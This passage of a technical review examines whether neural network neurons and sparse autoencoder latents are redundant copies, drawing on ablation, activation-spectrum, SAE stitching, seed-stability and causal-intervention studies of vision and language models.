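| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

The number of neurons the classifier needs varies much less than the width of the layer. For CIFAR-10, it is between about 100 and 205 in all four networks. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared, and when the layer had eight neurons, the classifier needed nearly all of them.

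The results for Flowers count against the idea that 90 per cent of ResNet50's neurons are copies. If the 2,048 neurons formed groups of ten exact copies, a random half of the layer would include at least one neuron from 99.9 per cent of the groups. That half would carry almost all of the layer's information, whatever the task. But half the layer was not enough to reach 90 per cent of full accuracy on Flowers, so large groups of copies can't make up most of this layer. It could still contain pairs or a few larger groups.

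Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and one with a penalty on correlations between neurons. Neither changed the diffused redundancy much. If the redundancy came mainly from duplicate neurons, the correlation penalty should have reduced it, unless the penalty was too weak.

A more likely source is that the layer's activity varies mainly along a limited number of directions. When $k$ exceeded about 20 per cent of the neurons in ResNet50's layer, $k$ random neurons did about as well as the first $k$ principal components (the directions of greatest variance). A joint code in which each neuron mixes several signals would give this result, as in the wide classifiers of Doimo and colleagues. The mixing is probably not completely random, though, because random neurons did better than an equal number of random mixtures of the whole layer. If the neurons were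 themselves random mixtures, the two should do about equally well.

The 90 per cent threshold can also hide a division of labour among neurons. Dropping neurons reduced accuracy mostly on a few classes, as one would expect if some of the dropped neurons handled special cases.

### What the activation spectrum can show

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, inferred redundancy without removing any neurons. They calculated the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. Its eigenvalues, in order of size, are the variances along the principal components. Marshall and Kirchner fitted them with a power law,

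$$\lambda_k \propto k^{\alpha}$$

With an exponent $\alpha$ of −1, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first. A more negative exponent means activity stays closer to a few directions, which they interpret as more redundancy.

In a variational autoencoder built on ResNet-18, the exponent was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle and fell below −1 again near the end. By this measure, the middle layers had the least redundancy. In GPT-2 XL, a language model, the exponent stayed above −1 throughout. Higher dropout in the autoencoder generally made the exponent more negative.

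They also compared networks with an ideal efficient code. If a fraction $S$ of features is absent from a typical input, and each feature that is present carries $H$ bits, the code needs

$$R = 1 - S + \frac{-S\log_2 S - (1-S)\log_2(1-S)}{H}$$

dimensions per feature. The last term covers the cost of recording which features are present. With 90 per cent of features absent and 32 bits for each one present, 100 features fit into 11.5 dimensions. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues came close to this limit, apart from some ranges of sparsity in which they kept a less efficient arrangement.

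Noise makes such a dense code fragile. If 20 per cent of neurons drop out in each of five layers, a code without redundancy keeps about 33 per cent of its capacity, while a code that corrects errors at every layer can keep 80 per cent. But error correction doesn't require copies, and it can favour a joint code that needs fewer neurons. Protecting two signals, $a$ and $b$, against the loss of any one neuron takes four neurons with copies but three with a joint code. The three neurons carry $a$, $b$ and $a+b$, and any two of them determine both signals.

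The spectrum doesn't distinguish these arrangements. Suppose four neurons carry $a$, $a$, $b$ and $b$, where the two signals are independent and each has variance 1. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0. If the four neurons carry $a$, $b$, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, no neuron is a copy of another, but the eigenvalues are still 2, 2, 0 and 0. In general, rotating the activations changes what the neurons carry but not the spectrum.

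The fitted exponent can also fail to reveal copied neurons. Duplicating every neuron in a layer doubles each eigenvalue and adds zeros at the end of the list. Marshall and Kirchner fitted the exponent to components 10 to 50, and duplication wouldn't change the slope over that range. The sharp drop they saw in the later layers, especially with high dropout, is better evidence of spare neurons, but it doesn't show whether those neurons are copies.

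The spectrum is more useful for recognising a feature that is divided among several neurons. Three copies of an on/off top-bar detector have one nonzero eigenvalue, 0.33. If each neuron instead responds to a different third of the top-bar images, the eigenvalues are 0.042, 0.042 and 0.036, so the neurons correctly appear non-redundant.

The two studies seem to disagree about dropout, which steepened the spectrum in one study but hardly changed how many neurons could be removed in the other. However, they used different networks, and a classifier may need only directions that are already prominent without dropout.

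*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study reporting that attention outputs, one of the signals passed between a language model's layers, occupy fewer dimensions than they have available. This strengthens the case that activity in large networks concentrates in fewer directions than a layer has coordinates, but it doesn't show whether any two neurons respond alike.

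### Duplicate latents

Copies among SAE latents are a separate matter. *Beyond Sparsity* (Pan, Wang and Lei, 2025) reported that only 85 per cent of features were unique in standard TopK SAEs reading activations from two small language models, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. Its example of redundancy is a pair of latents both described as "words ending in 'ing'", with interpretability scores of 0.56 and 0.57.

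If the other 15 per cent all belong to pairs, 30 of every 100 latents have a twin, but if they all belong to one large group, only 16 do. The figure's meaning also depends on how alike two latents must be to count as duplicates, and the poster gives no rule for this. The poster separately scores how much of a collection of features an SAE covers, using the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If the 85 per cent figure comes from a similar comparison, or from comparing descriptions, some "duplicates" could be latents that activate on different inputs.

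Pan and colleagues reduced the redundancy by applying dropout to the SAE's inputs and training it to reconstruct the original activations. This made the features more diverse without lowering their interpretability. As argued earlier, noise in a network's input does not favor redundant copies.

### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

If extra latents mostly handle narrower cases, a larger SAE should use several latents for what a smaller one represents with one. Bussmann and Leask tested this in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by moving latents between SAEs. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small, using an L1 penalty.

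They compared the two smallest SAEs, which have 768 and 1,536 latents. For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder column in the smaller one, and they called the latent novel if the cosine similarity was at most 0.7. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 (43 per cent) were novel and 879 were similar. One novel latent responded to the phrase "make sure", for which the smaller SAE had no close match.

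They then added each latent to the smaller SAE, one at a time. The reconstruction error fell for 96 per cent of the novel latents and rose for 68 per cent of the similar ones. It rose because the smaller SAE already supplied most of what the similar latents added, so the total overshot. This shows that the similar latents carry information the smaller SAE already has, but not that they are copies, because a latent that handles only a third of a feature's cases would cause the same overshoot in those cases.

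Swapping latents is more informative. When Bussmann and Leask replaced latents in the smaller SAE with their similar counterparts from the larger one, most swaps reduced the number of latents active at a time. If several counterparts were copies of the latent they replaced, they would fire together and the number would rise. The drop suggests that they fire on different inputs, as sparse coding predicts.

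The full range of SAEs supports the same conclusion. As the width grew 128-fold, the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. The average latent was therefore active on 4.6 per cent of inputs in the smallest SAE and on 0.04 per cent in the largest. Dead latents could explain part of that fall, but the reconstruction error also fell by more than half, so many of the new latents must have been useful.

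A reader asked whether the latents that replace a broader one activate together or at different times, which is the correlation test from earlier. The researchers replied that the smallest SAE had a latent for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 latents had separate latents for single days and some that covered several days. This is a divided feature, though the multi-day latents mean the division isn't perfectly clean.

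*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) repeats the stitching experiments on the same GPT-2 SAEs and adds two SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, for the larger language model Gemma 2 2B.

A threshold of 0.7 is a loose standard for calling two latents similar. It corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so even the earlier pair of atoms 40 degrees apart would count as similar.

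### Do different seeds give the same latents?

An SAE that finds the network's own features should find the same ones from any random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160m. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

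Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at a time. They matched latents between SAEs by comparing only decoder columns, and several latents could match the same partner. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text). SAEs with an L1 penalty were far more consistent, with 81 per cent of latents stable and 0.3 per cent unstable at a similar level of activity. However, these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83 per cent of the variance compared with 89 per cent for the TopK SAEs.

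One check in these studies bears on copies, though the studies weren't designed to find them. Suppose one SAE has three copies of a latent and another SAE has only one. All three can be matched if latents may share a partner, but only one can if each needs a different partner. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both rules, and the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8 per cent. So either surplus copies must be rare in these SAEs, or each latent must have about the same number of copies in every run. That is hard to reconcile with 15 per cent of latents being duplicates, unless the SAEs differ greatly or Pan and colleagues used a looser definition of a duplicate.

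The unstable latents are not copies of stable ones either, because a close copy would match the same partners in other SAEs and so would be stable itself. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents were less active than stable ones and often responded to surface details, such as fragments of words. The unstable latents' decoder columns were concentrated in fewer dimensions, and those dimensions were similar across seeds, although the individual columns were not.

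To see how this could happen, they generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds found the eighty almost every time, but a latent for one of the twenty had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Neighbouring directions in the plane are 18 degrees apart on average, so latents can cover it in many almost equally good ways. A stroke that can lean at any angle poses the same problem, because each run can divide the range of angles differently, even if no latent is a copy of another.

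However, agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a latent is real. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of SAEs on data with 512 known features. Latents that resembled each other across the pair were more likely to match a true feature (correlation 0.625). But in some runs, about 15 seldom-active latents in each SAE closely resembled latents in the other SAE and matched no true feature.

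### Known features and random networks

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on a more realistic version of their 3,200-feature data, in which some features were far more common than others. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found mainly the most common features. An SAE that recovers 9 per cent has found fewer than 300 features with its 3,200 latents, but we can't tell from this score, or from Conjecture's, what the other latents do.

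A better search for the coefficients may not help SAEs learn the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs using matching pursuit, which picks latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left over, improved reconstruction by exploiting interference between overlapping features, without learning the true features.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* adds two reference points for tests on synthetic data: SAEs with deliberately damaged weights, and an ideal SAE whose 4,096 latents are the first 4,096 true features. A redundancy measure should find no copies in the ideal SAE, even among features that often occur together.

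Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the SAEs' reconstruction and automated interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stability of the latents did differ between trained and random models. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared and unstable ones dominated.

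### An SAE's latents are sparse by design

The results for random networks point to the main limit on what SAEs can show about sparse coding. In a TopK SAE, the experimenter sets the sparsity. An SAE with 16,384 latents, set to keep 64 active, uses 0.4 per cent of them for every input, even noise. Good reconstruction shows that a sparse description of the activations is possible, but the network may not use one.

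Suppose a network represents an angle with two neurons, one carrying its cosine and the other its sine. Both are active for nearly every angle, and neither is redundant. An SAE trained on these two activations, with sixteen latents of which only one may be active at a time, can space its atoms 22.5 degrees apart and explain 98.7 per cent of the variance. The SAE then has a perfectly divided feature, with sixteen similar latents that never fire together, even though the network's neurons don't divide the feature this way. With 32 latents, the SAE would explain 99.7 per cent and divide the feature twice as finely.

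The latents that split in larger SAEs are therefore good evidence about how sparse coding treats a variable feature, but weak evidence about why a network's own neurons resemble one another. Even if the activations suit a sparse description unusually well, the data may be the cause. Text is already sparse, because any one word appears in few places, and a network with random weights can preserve some of that sparsity.

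Many of these SAEs also weren't trained on neuron activations. Those for GPT-2 small were trained on the residual stream, a running total that each layer of a language model takes as input and adds to. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward layer, which already mixes the activity of that layer's neurons.

### Can causal tests supply the missing evidence?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that experiments can test whether the network uses what a latent represents. If changing the latent changes the network's behaviour in the expected way, the latent is more than a convenient description. In a test of this kind, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the SAE's reconstruction and put the result back into GPT-2. Removing stable latents made the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones had only a modest effect.

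Korznikov and colleagues used a more demanding test with facts about cities. In a statement such as "Paris is in France", they set some of the latents for "Paris" to their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but leaves other facts alone, such as the language people speak there. The score averages success at both. One common kind of SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at higher activity levels. It scored 0.57 to 0.62 with decoder directions fixed at random, and 0.63 with a random encoder at the one activity level reported.

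So learned directions help, but random ones achieve most of the same effect. With 73,728 latents to choose from, the experimenters can often find a combination that makes the edit. The partly random SAEs mentioned earlier matched the trained ones, but they are a weaker control than they may seem, because their directions only had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random start. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, that still lets a latent reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction.

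Even a perfect score would not show that the network's code is sparse. In the two-neuron example, switching on the latent for one range of angles would make later layers respond as if the angle were in that range, so the intervention would succeed even though the network has no neuron for that range. A causal test on latents can show that the network uses a distinction, but not how many neurons are involved in making it.

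To test whether two similar latents are redundant, an experimenter could replace one latent's contribution, wherever it fires, with an equally strong contribution from the other. If the network's behaviour changes, the difference between the latents affects what the network does. If it doesn't change, the two may function as one feature in the network, and the SAE may have introduced the split.

Learning about neurons requires removing neurons, and the SAEs in *Towards Monosemanticity* offer a starting point because they take the activations of 512 neurons directly as input. For each of the three base64 latents, one could find the neurons that drive it most, then remove those neurons separately and together on each kind of string. The division of labor between the latents exists in the network itself if they depend on different neurons, but only in the SAE if they depend on different levels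 of activity in the same neurons.
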